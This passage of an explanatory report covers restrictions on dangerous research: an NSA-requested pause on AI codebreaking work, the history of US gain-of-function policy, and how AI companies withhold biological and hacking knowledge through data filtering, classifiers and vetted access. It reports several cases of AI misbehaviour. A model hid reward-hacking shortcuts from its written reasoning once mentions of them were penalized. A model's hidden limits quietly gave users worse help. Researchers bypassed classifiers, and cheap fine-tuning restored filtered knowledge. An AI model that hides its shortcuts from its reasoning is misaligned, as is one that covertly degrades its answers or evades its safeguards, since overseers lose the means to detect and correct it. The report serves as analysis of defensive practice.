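The hint was probably less valuable than the one Flerov drew from the silence of American journals. Any codebreaking agency already knew that elliptic curves protected much of the world's traffic, so it learned only that an attack was more feasible than it had thought. Chen's reported instructions to OpenAI's staff revealed even less. They prohibited work on factoring, discrete logarithms (the problem behind elliptic curves), lattices and Boolean satisfiability, which together cover most of the famous hard problems that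 a codebreaker would try anyway.

There is no public evidence that a rival has taken up the subject because of the warning. But only a few days had passed when Reuters published its report, and a government that started such research would keep it secret.

Most of this information came from the warning and the leaks around it, not from the pause. Defenders could not act unless the NSA told them what to replace, and attackers could read the same list. Saying nothing would have kept the clue from attackers but left everyone on the weak method. Since the replacement takes years to install, silence would have been a bad choice unless the NSA was confident it could keep the secret that long.

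### Curiosity, compliance and the cost to defenders

Public interest in broken encryption grew, but the growth began before the pause became public and was largely a reaction to AI's progress in mathematics. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, accidentally added to it when he shared the website of the new cryptographers' group, and he then had to explain that it was unrelated to Anthropic. There is no sign that curious amateurs have tried to break elliptic curves, and they could not afford to if Cook's cost estimate is roughly right.

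The financial reaction was more serious. Wheatley reports that bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value and Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, lost 15%. He attributes the losses to a disclosure on Friday, December 4, but Constantin (2026), in *Prince: ‘assume anything that uses RSA’ after NSA encryption guidance*, reports that bitcoin was already at a two-year low on Thursday, and Reuters linked the fall to Wednesday's announcement. According to a report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the owners of four bitcoin wallets inactive for nearly 17 years moved 50 bitcoins from each wallet to newer kinds of address within hours of the government's warning.

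These losses are a cost, but they don't mean the pause backfired, since the NSA wanted to prevent codebreaking, not support the price of bitcoin. It is also unclear how much secrecy added to the losses, because investors would have sold after a full disclosure too. Vagueness may have increased the selling by leaving owners of small wallets to imagine that a thief could empty them that night. The bitcoin researcher Justin Drake told people with less than $10 million that they only needed to watch out for scams.

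The attention also helped the NSA. Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward by several years. A quiet restriction works better when the aim is to limit how many people read something, as with the library books, but a warning has to reach readers to work.

Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. The request could not bind foreign laboratories. The proposed limits on commercial users would cover American companies' customers, but those customers could switch to weaker open-weight models that nobody can supervise.

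So far there is no evidence that the research has moved abroad. The draft rules are more likely than the pause to drive it abroad, because American AI companies employ experts from many countries. A clearance requirement would force the companies to seek exemptions or restrict the work to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work after the government classified it. They would then have a strong reason to take jobs elsewhere, and would take their knowledge with them.

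Defenders have already gone without information they needed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, which owns the civilian standards, published a single statement that named no algorithm, and that the experts who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. People who had to decide what to replace had only conflicting hints to go on. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, while Valsorda thought RSA might be safe for now.

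Otto's report caused a different confusion by linking the NSA's warning to the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Those papers concern the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the methods the NSA wanted people to adopt. A reader could easily have concluded that the replacements were weak and that it was better to wait to migrate. Anthropic and OpenAI did not officially correct this false explanation, which might have discouraged migration, for three days. On December 5 they said that the weaknesses they had reported had nothing to do with the lattice papers.

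The pause itself may do more harm than the secrecy. Hundreds of thousands of organisations are supposed to move to lattice cryptography, and they need to know whether it is sound. The best way to find out is to have the strongest available models attack it. Chen reportedly told OpenAI's researchers to avoid lattice problems, among other subjects. Valsorda took some comfort from Anthropic's lattice papers, because they showed that the AI companies had examined the new standards and found nothing worse than a theoretical weakness. A long pause would deprive defenders of such reassurance during the move, when they most need it.

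Vaikuntanathan asked researchers in November to use advanced models to test existing systems before real attackers did, which is the opposite of pausing. Castro mentions that this kind of outside testing mattered in the 1990s, when the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the government's Clipper chip.

But a pause could help defenders if they used the time to replace the old elliptic curves, because 256-bit keys will remain hard to break until someone finds a better attack. This would justify pausing research on elliptic curves until the main systems had migrated, while researchers kept testing lattices. The reports give no end date or condition for the actual pause, and they do not suggest that the draft rules would be temporary.

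### HAWK and the open route

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. On July 28, 2026, it published the attack on the HAWK signature scheme that Claude Mythos Preview had found at a cost of about $100,000. The attack halved the scheme's effective key strength, so a key that had offered 128 bits of security would now offer 64, which a rich attacker could break. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and its designers withdrew it the day after publication, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

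Openness worked so well because nobody had deployed HAWK. There were no recorded messages to decrypt, signatures to forge or equipment to replace, and a proposal can be withdrawn with one announcement. Attackers gained nothing from the publication, while other cryptographers could check the result and avoid the same mistake in their own designs. If NIST had approved HAWK and browser makers had spent five years installing it, the same paper would have put HAWK's users at risk.

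The lattice papers of November are a harder case, because people already use ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic published them anyway, and Goldwasser thought the findings deserved serious attention from scientists. The new attack needs an astronomically large quantum computer, so criminals could not use it, but designers of future systems learned where the safety margin was thinner than they had believed.

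Anthropic thus published when a scheme had no users or an attack was far from practical, and withheld its methods otherwise. This sensible rule is close to what Goldwasser recommends, but researchers can apply it only after they have found the attack. They don't know beforehand whether a search will lead to a harmless theorem, the timely withdrawal of a scheme or a danger to the whole internet, and a pause on the research prevents all three.

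Letting the NSA see results first would fit this practice better than requiring security clearances, provided that the agency answered quickly and did not hold back results like the HAWK attack. HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme the next day only because Anthropic was free to tell them, and everyone else, what was wrong with it.

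## Limits on research that makes viruses more dangerous

A new attack on a cipher harms nobody until somebody uses it, so Anthropic could find the weakness in HAWK before deciding whether to publish. Virologists are less able to put off that decision, because a flu virus they make more contagious could infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic before anyone has written a paper. Since 2011 the US government has moved from asking journals to leave out some details of such experiments to refusing to fund them.

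The experiments are a kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of this research, such as altering a bacterium to make insulin, is uncontroversial. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape the body's defences.

### The ferret experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds. It didn't spread from person to person, but health officials feared it might evolve to do so. Late that year, two research teams had papers under review at *Science* and *Nature* describing how they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu passes between people. The US health department had paid for the work.

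*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how officials asked an advisory board of outside experts to review the papers. The board, which had no power over the journals, recommended that they publish the papers without "certain details" that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, the board changed its mind and voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

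The board's request came too late to do much. The teams had already finished the experiments, and news that such a virus was possible spread around the world with the controversy. Withholding the methods could still have helped, because they were a data hazard in Bostrom's sense, but the journals printed them. The request therefore drew attention to the papers without keeping anything in them secret, though few of the new readers probably had a laboratory where they could use what they read.

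Meanwhile, the researchers voluntarily paused their work, as biologists had done with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it and ended it only after a year. By then three leading flu researchers had written that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. The people whose work was in question had decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Armstrong's complaint about internal review applies here, although a purely self-interested group would probably not have stopped for a year.

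In 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding such experiments on H5N1. The first, which Epstein considers the most important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, required that the altered virus be one that could also arise naturally. Studying a virus that would never arise naturally gives little protection, because it could probably cause an epidemic only by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

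### The pause of 2014 and the review of 2017

In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of the accidents involved viruses that scientists had made more dangerous, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories could be trusted with such viruses.

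Scientists then split into two camps. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. They added that weighing the risks and benefits of such research is difficult because nobody can predict its results.

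On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped federal funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause covered every federal agency, so a researcher turned down by one couldn't get funding from another. An agency head could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

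The pause was to last until the government had adopted a new policy after wide consultation. That took just over three years. It involved two international meetings, a risk-benefit analysis by a private contractor and another report from the advisory board. In January 2017 the White House published its guidance, and in December the health department put it into practice and resumed funding. (For agencies that never set up their own review, the pause stayed in force.)

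Under the new system, a panel above the funding agency had to review any project likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Work on surveillance and vaccines was exempt. Klotz and Koblentz, both members of an arms-control group's scientific panel, thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

In seven years the panel reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. People who had helped to write the policy were surprised there were so few. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said their institution did research that might create the kind of pathogens the policy covered. Several of them may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein still puts the number of institutions in the tens. He concludes that either the respondents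 misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the work it was meant to cover.

A replacement policy issued in May 2024 dropped the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines and lowered the threshold for virulence. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, and Epstein could find no explanation for this. The policy was due to take effect a year later.

### From the 2025 order to the 2026 ban

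In May 2025, just as the new rules were due to start, President Trump ordered the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other federal funders to suspend work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and called for a stricter policy. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

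The stricter policy came fourteen months later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. The definition has two parts. First, the research must seek, achieve or run "a substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
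2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated one.

Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as harm to health, farming or the economy. A project that only *might* produce one of the seven outcomes, and might have such consequences, can still receive funding after a review.

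The researcher leading a project must decide which category it belongs to and confirm this in writing. If there is any doubt, a committee of at least five experts at the university helps assess the risks. A designated university official certifies every application. The funding agency checks the answers and sends doubtful projects to a single independent review body, which should respond within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. This body may also audit up to a quarter of the applications from researchers who said they had nothing to declare.

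A researcher who finds that an experiment may have exceeded the policy's limits must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who break the rules, and their employers, can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so falsely certifying compliance could lead to a lawsuit.

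Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves countries or institutions that the government considers a threat. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer but not to build it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that a group of officials will instead monitor research that combines AI and biology. The exemption makes less sense if the main fear is misuse than if it is an accident, since computer work can't expose anyone to a pathogen. Fear of misuse is why some AI developers try to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of their models.

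The new system had apparently not started by late November 2026. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the expected start. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their instructions, until November 17, 2026, but another gives them 180 days, until January 16, 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes that included a notice of November 16, still had the policy under future changes.

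The 2025 suspension continues until the system starts. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that all work flagged under the order stays on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The interim rule is therefore stricter than the permanent one for borderline projects, which could resume after review if a body existed to review them. By December 2026 the suspension had lasted about 19 months. The flu researchers' pause, announced as 60 days, had also run long, lasting about a year.

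### What counts as dangerous

In its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) describes the new policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that he had cautiously supported the 2025 order, while other experts complained that its wording was vague.

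The text supports Lipsitch. A scientist might grow drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn how resistance develops. That scientist is seeking the third outcome on the list, resistance to treatment, so whether the government bans the work depends entirely on whether it "could" have significant consequences for society. One reviewer might say no because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, while another might say yes because resistant tuberculosis already kills many people.

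The line between banned and reviewable work is no clearer. The policy defines an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". It does not specify how much likelier the outcome must be for the risk to become substantial, which is the point at which a project is banned rather than reviewed. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits for new medicines against the possible harm, which brings back the case-by-case judgement that a ban is supposed to remove. A borderline project needs a plan for reducing risks to get funding, but the policy defines that plan as "not a plan" for allowing borderline research.

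Some vagueness is unavoidable. Earlier policies covered results that researchers could "reasonably anticipate", and some scientists objected that nobody would do an experiment if they already knew its result. Epstein answers that a rule for preventing dangerous experiments has to rely on a forecast, since it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have been done. But the 2026 definition also covers research that achieves a listed outcome nobody foresaw, so a project can begin legally and become forbidden because of its result.

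Lists of named pathogens avoid much of this trouble. The government's first general policy, in 2012, combined 15 named agents and toxins with seven types of result, so a researcher could at least tell whether the agent was on the list. But a list misses new threats, including harmless organisms that someone makes dangerous, so the advisory board had good reason to move in 2016 to a definition based on the properties of the finished pathogen. That definition still required the pathogen to be likely both to spread widely and to cause serious disease in people. The 2026 policy requires neither, and its "biological agents" include microbes that spoil food or damage equipment.

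There were four reviews in seven years under a narrow definition, whereas a broad one stopped 40 projects at once. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the broad definition suspended projects before any review. But they suggest that the effect of a research ban depends heavily on how it defines the research it covers and on the officials who apply it.

The penalties make the vagueness a bigger problem. A researcher who fails to recognize a dangerous result can lose five years of funding, while one who reports too much loses a few months. Cautious universities will probably report too much or steer their staff towards other subjects. According to 虎嗅网, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. That motive is hard to prove, but the rules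 would have some of this effect even if nobody intended it.

### The measured cost of an earlier set of rules

No one seems to have measured how much the 2014 pause or the 2025 suspension harmed science. The nearest evidence concerns "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that Congress put under much tighter control in 2002, after someone had posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Laboratories had to register and secure their stocks, and the government checked the background of everyone with access. The rules also banned certain types of experiments. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials projected the rules would cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first full year.

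In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared how many papers American scientists published from this research per million dollars of funding before and after the rules. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that was not on the list.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | After | Fall | Fall relative to *Klebsiella* |
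|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

The last column adjusts for whatever made all research of this type more expensive. The number of *Klebsiella* papers per million dollars fell 1.5-fold (26 ÷ 17), even though *Klebsiella* research faced no new rules. Dividing the 5.7-fold fall for anthrax by this leaves about 3.7, and the same calculation for Ebola leaves about 1.5. If the rules caused all the remaining difference, they made an anthrax paper nearly four times as expensive.

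The rules almost certainly didn't cause all of the drop in papers per dollar. The anthrax letters also led to a large increase in funding. After 2002, more scientists published more papers on both listed organisms. For the number of anthrax papers to rise while papers per dollar fell 5.7-fold, anthrax funding must have grown more than 5.7-fold. A field that receives so much money so quickly spends some of it on new buildings and on training newcomers, and the resulting papers appear years later, if at all. *Klebsiella* had no comparable increase in funding, so we can't use it to estimate what the money alone would have done.

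The difference between anthrax and Ebola supports the same explanation. Both came under the same rules, yet the adjusted fall was much larger for anthrax, the organism in the letters and the obvious target for new spending. Another possible explanation is that the rules changed less for Ebola scientists, who already had to work in a few laboratories with the highest level of containment.

The researchers also found that scientists left the field more quickly than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Even so, the rules did not destroy research on these organisms, despite some biologists' fears. But the select-agent rules mostly controlled who could keep a pathogen, and a generous budget helped laboratories comply, whereas a ban on funding offers no such help.

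### Private money and work abroad

Every American policy since 2012 has applied only to work with federal money. The government can attach conditions to its grants, but it needs a law to control what a company or foundation pays for. A university that takes federal life-science money must now report annually on any privately funded work of this type. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and warned that it might otherwise have trouble getting federal money later. The 2025 order called for officials to explore further action on private research.

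That leaves an obvious way around the ban, but no public count shows how many researchers have taken it. Few may be able to, because an experiment on a pandemic virus needs a high-containment laboratory, trained staff and usually a university, and most universities with such laboratories depend on federal grants. Like Oppenheimer's nuclear materials, these resources are easier to restrict than a cryptographer's proof.

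Research can move abroad more easily when a field has laboratories in many countries, and American rules can't stop foreign governments from funding it. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern and requires other foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards. This keeps American money out of badly supervised work. It also gives up some influence, because a funder can set conditions only for the laboratories it pays.

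NIH's funding of the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China is the most disputed case. The institute combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice with a human receptor. Critics say this was the kind of work the 2014 pause had stopped. NIH had decided the grant fell outside the pause, but required the institute to stop and report back if any combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original.

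At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, insisted that it had not. Epstein attributes the dispute to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, and the experiments had done that. Fauci meant work that required special review, and NIH had judged that these experiments didn't require it. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make that judgement because the policy's wording left room for it.

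Even if Paul was right about the pause, the Wuhan work is weak evidence of displacement. The institute was already a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, and nobody has shown that the pause sent the work there. If the pause should have covered the grant, officials failed to apply it. The case also provides no certain evidence about accidents. NIH says that the viruses in the project were too genetically different to have become the one that causes COVID-19, and there is still no conclusive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals.

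### Whether the limits prevented an accident

Nobody knows whether any of these restrictions prevented an epidemic, and there is probably no way to find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2014 pause stopped work in twenty laboratories for three years, and that each laboratory would otherwise have had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. The chance of at least one pandemic without the pause would have been 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%. Since there would have been a 94% chance of no pandemic anyway, the absence of one during those three years is almost no evidence that the pause worked.

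The same numbers show why critics of the research care so much. If a pandemic killed ten million people, a 6% chance of one would amount to about 600,000 deaths on average. If the yearly risk per laboratory were one in a million, the average would be about 600. The historical record can't settle which estimate is closer, because pandemics are too rare and their origins too disputed. It was reasonable for the Cambridge Working Group to want a quantitative assessment before the work went on, and for Scientists for Science to doubt that an accurate one was possible.

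The benefits are just as uncertain. Virologists argue that knowing which changes make a virus more dangerous helps them predict its evolution and prepare vaccines. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, warned that the 2026 policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. That would reduce accidents without stopping research, but would not stop someone from misusing a published method.

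If ASM is right, the ban could make natural epidemics worse. That would be a serious harm, but it would count as backfire only if the lost knowledge also left people less protected against an escaped or deliberately released virus. The two harms can't be separated completely, because the same vaccine often works against both natural and released viruses. The list of seven outcomes gave attackers few new hints, since the government had published a similar list in 2012.

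The case for a ban is strongest for viruses that could cause a pandemic but would be unlikely to arise outside a laboratory. Their risk may be large, and studying them offers little protection against other threats. The "No Blue Sky" principle covered roughly these experiments, and the 2026 policy does not restore it. The case is much weaker for the suspended tuberculosis projects, because the disease is already widespread and stopping the research delays knowledge that doctors could use against it now.

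## Keeping biological and hacking capabilities out of public AI models

The American ban on dangerous virus experiments exempts work done only on a computer. AI companies therefore mostly decide for themselves what information about viruses their models give the public, and much the same is true of hacking. Companies have three main ways to withhold such knowledge.

Developers can leave a dangerous subject out of a model's training data. The model and its copies then can't reveal that information, however a question is worded. But the information still exists elsewhere, and a user can put it in a prompt or train the model on it.

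Developers can train a model on the subject and then stop it from answering, by training it to refuse or by adding a classifier, a smaller program that screens requests and answers. The safeguards against codebreaking that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 presumably work this way. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguard, can still get the knowledge. A classifier also works only while the model runs on the company's own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. But a company can retrain a classifier in a few weeks, while fixing a mistake in the training data may require training the whole model again.

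The remaining method, vetted access, removes nothing from the model, so it protects the public only if the company judges its customers correctly and they don't lose or sell their accounts.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering on language models. They came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words.

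One model was trained on all the text. For the others, the researchers listed terms typical of dual-use biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a final phase with more specialized texts. In the milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase, and the researchers removed only those it classified as risky, about 5% of all documents in that phase. The second program cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged, so the strict filter was imprecise. Even with the second program, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

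The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a biological weapon would need. One sample question is about the mutations that appeared when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, the subject of the ferret papers that journals published in 2012. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models had little of this knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

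They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on new material. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods.

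That is a large improvement on a very weak standard. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, but it is still a lot of text for one person to collect, equal to perhaps two thousand books on a narrow and technical subject.

Filtering did much less when a user supplied the missing facts in the conversation or a search tool fetched them. The filtered models could still use this information, because a model that reads well can also understand text about viruses. This is a serious limit now that many AI products search the web. The researchers got some extra protection from circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful material becomes scrambled. None of their defences held against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

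Filtering therefore protects best against people who have neither the documents nor the skill to retrain a model. There are many such people, and some may be dangerous. But filtering does little to hinder a trained virologist who can find the same information in a library.

### Leaving viruses out of protein models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by guessing hidden parts of these chains, much as a text model guesses words. Developers usually release these models with open weights, so they can't rely on classifiers and have mostly turned to filtering the training data. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. They found that this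 made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins.

Neither result shows how long the protection lasts once the model is public. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all with the same amount of training. They trained some on every protein and removed a set of proteins from the data for others, ranging from those of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives. They then tested how well each model filled in hidden parts of a protein, predicted the effects of mutations, and identified which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds.

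In this study, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened with model size, contrary to the worry that bigger models will work out the missing knowledge from everything else they know. The researchers scored predictions about mutations by how closely a model's ranking agreed with laboratory measurements, with 1 for perfect agreement. Between the smallest and the largest size, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On all other proteins, both kinds improved by about 0.23. The gap on viral proteins was statistically clear only for the two largest models, and for the largest it was 0.124.

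The loss varied a lot between virus families, however. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models had handled best. Performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed, and the unfiltered models may have had little ability there to lose. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter has worked against the viruses of most concern, such as those that could cause a pandemic, without testing it on them.

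The filter was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the largest took only about $80 of computer time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable collection of texts and knew how to train a model.

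The two studies' numbers are compatible, although O'Brien's team calls filtering resistant to tampering and Maiwald's team calls it not durable. O'Brien's team compared filtering with safeguards that people can remove at almost no cost, while Maiwald's team compared it with what an attacker could afford. If the cost kept rising in proportion to model size, restoring the filtered capabilities of a protein model a hundred times larger than the largest one studied would cost about $8,000. That might deter a curious student, but not a government or a well-funded group.

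Money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting the right data and having the skill to use it. Both estimates leave these out, and they may be what stops most people. The studies also measured test scores, and a high score on viral proteins is still far from a working virus, which someone would need a laboratory to make.

A newer technique might combine filtering with vetted access. During training, the developer steers the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model's parameters, then removes that part before release. One training run would produce both a public model without that knowledge and a complete model for trusted users. Researchers have tried this only on fairly small models.

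### Screening what the model writes

The companies with the strongest models rely mainly on refusals and classifiers. One likely reason is that they want to sell the same knowledge to vaccine designers and security teams. Another is that hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming, because a model that has never seen insecure code will have trouble avoiding it.

Rules about what a model writes can fail in a way that filtering can't. Google's October 2026 account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean that the model took fewer of them, since the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read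 only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved. Punishing the mention of an act gives the model a reason to leave it out of its notes but no particular reason to stop, and the developer loses one of the few ways of noticing the act. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers have to penalize the act itself, which requires a way to detect it other than the model's own account.

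Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the model they guard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how they work in Fable, the company's strongest model for the general public. The classifier learns from written rules that separate permitted from restricted subjects. When it detects a restricted subject, it passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less knowledge of biology, which answers instead. Anthropic deliberately makes the restricted area wide enough that the classifier also catches some requests that are very likely harmless.

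The company's own examples show why it can't cleanly separate dangerous work from legitimate work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The classifier has only the text to go on, and a person with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task in the same words as an honest researcher.

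No one can be sure that users won't find a way around a classifier. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, and Anthropic withdrew both. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned at the start of July with a new classifier that stops this technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and no one can calculate a similar figure for techniques that haven't been discovered yet.

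The model that takes over a blocked request can also be a weak point. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that when Anthropic tested attacks on the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful one ran on the substitute model. The classifier had caught these requests, but the weaker model then gave the attacker what was needed. So this arrangement can keep users away from the most advanced capabilities, but it protects against lesser ones only as well as the substitute does.

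### One model under two names

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model and cost the same, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

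Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers block most biology research, as well as risky security work such as writing attack code or testing a network by breaking into it. Biology requests still go to Opus 5, and security requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has widened access to the unrestricted version in stages. In April 2026 it offered the first Mythos only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for protecting the most critical software, which had roughly 200 partners by June. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, so that a security team can apply for as much as its work requires. Large corporate customers can also have Mythos scan their own code for weaknesses without going through the programme. For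 these scans, Anthropic controls what Mythos is used for more than who uses it, which is easier when the task is well defined.

Anthropic also keeps Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and it has found some worrying ones. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by the company in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. The research may have been innocent, since almost any serious work on pathogens could support a weapon. A check on professional credentials might well have let these scientists through, because vetting is better at excluding amateurs than at judging what a qualified person intends.

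Anthropic also tried a hidden restriction. At first, Fable 5 gave users less help with building advanced language models and did not tell them. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible.

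Studies of censorship give some support to the original plan, because people rarely try to get around an obstacle they haven't noticed. But the users of an AI model are paying customers who compare results, and many are programmers, so they notice a hidden limit more quickly than a library's readers notice a missing book. They also have a stronger complaint, because they may act on a deliberately poor answer, whereas a visible refusal at least lets them look elsewhere.

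### What defenders and biologists lose

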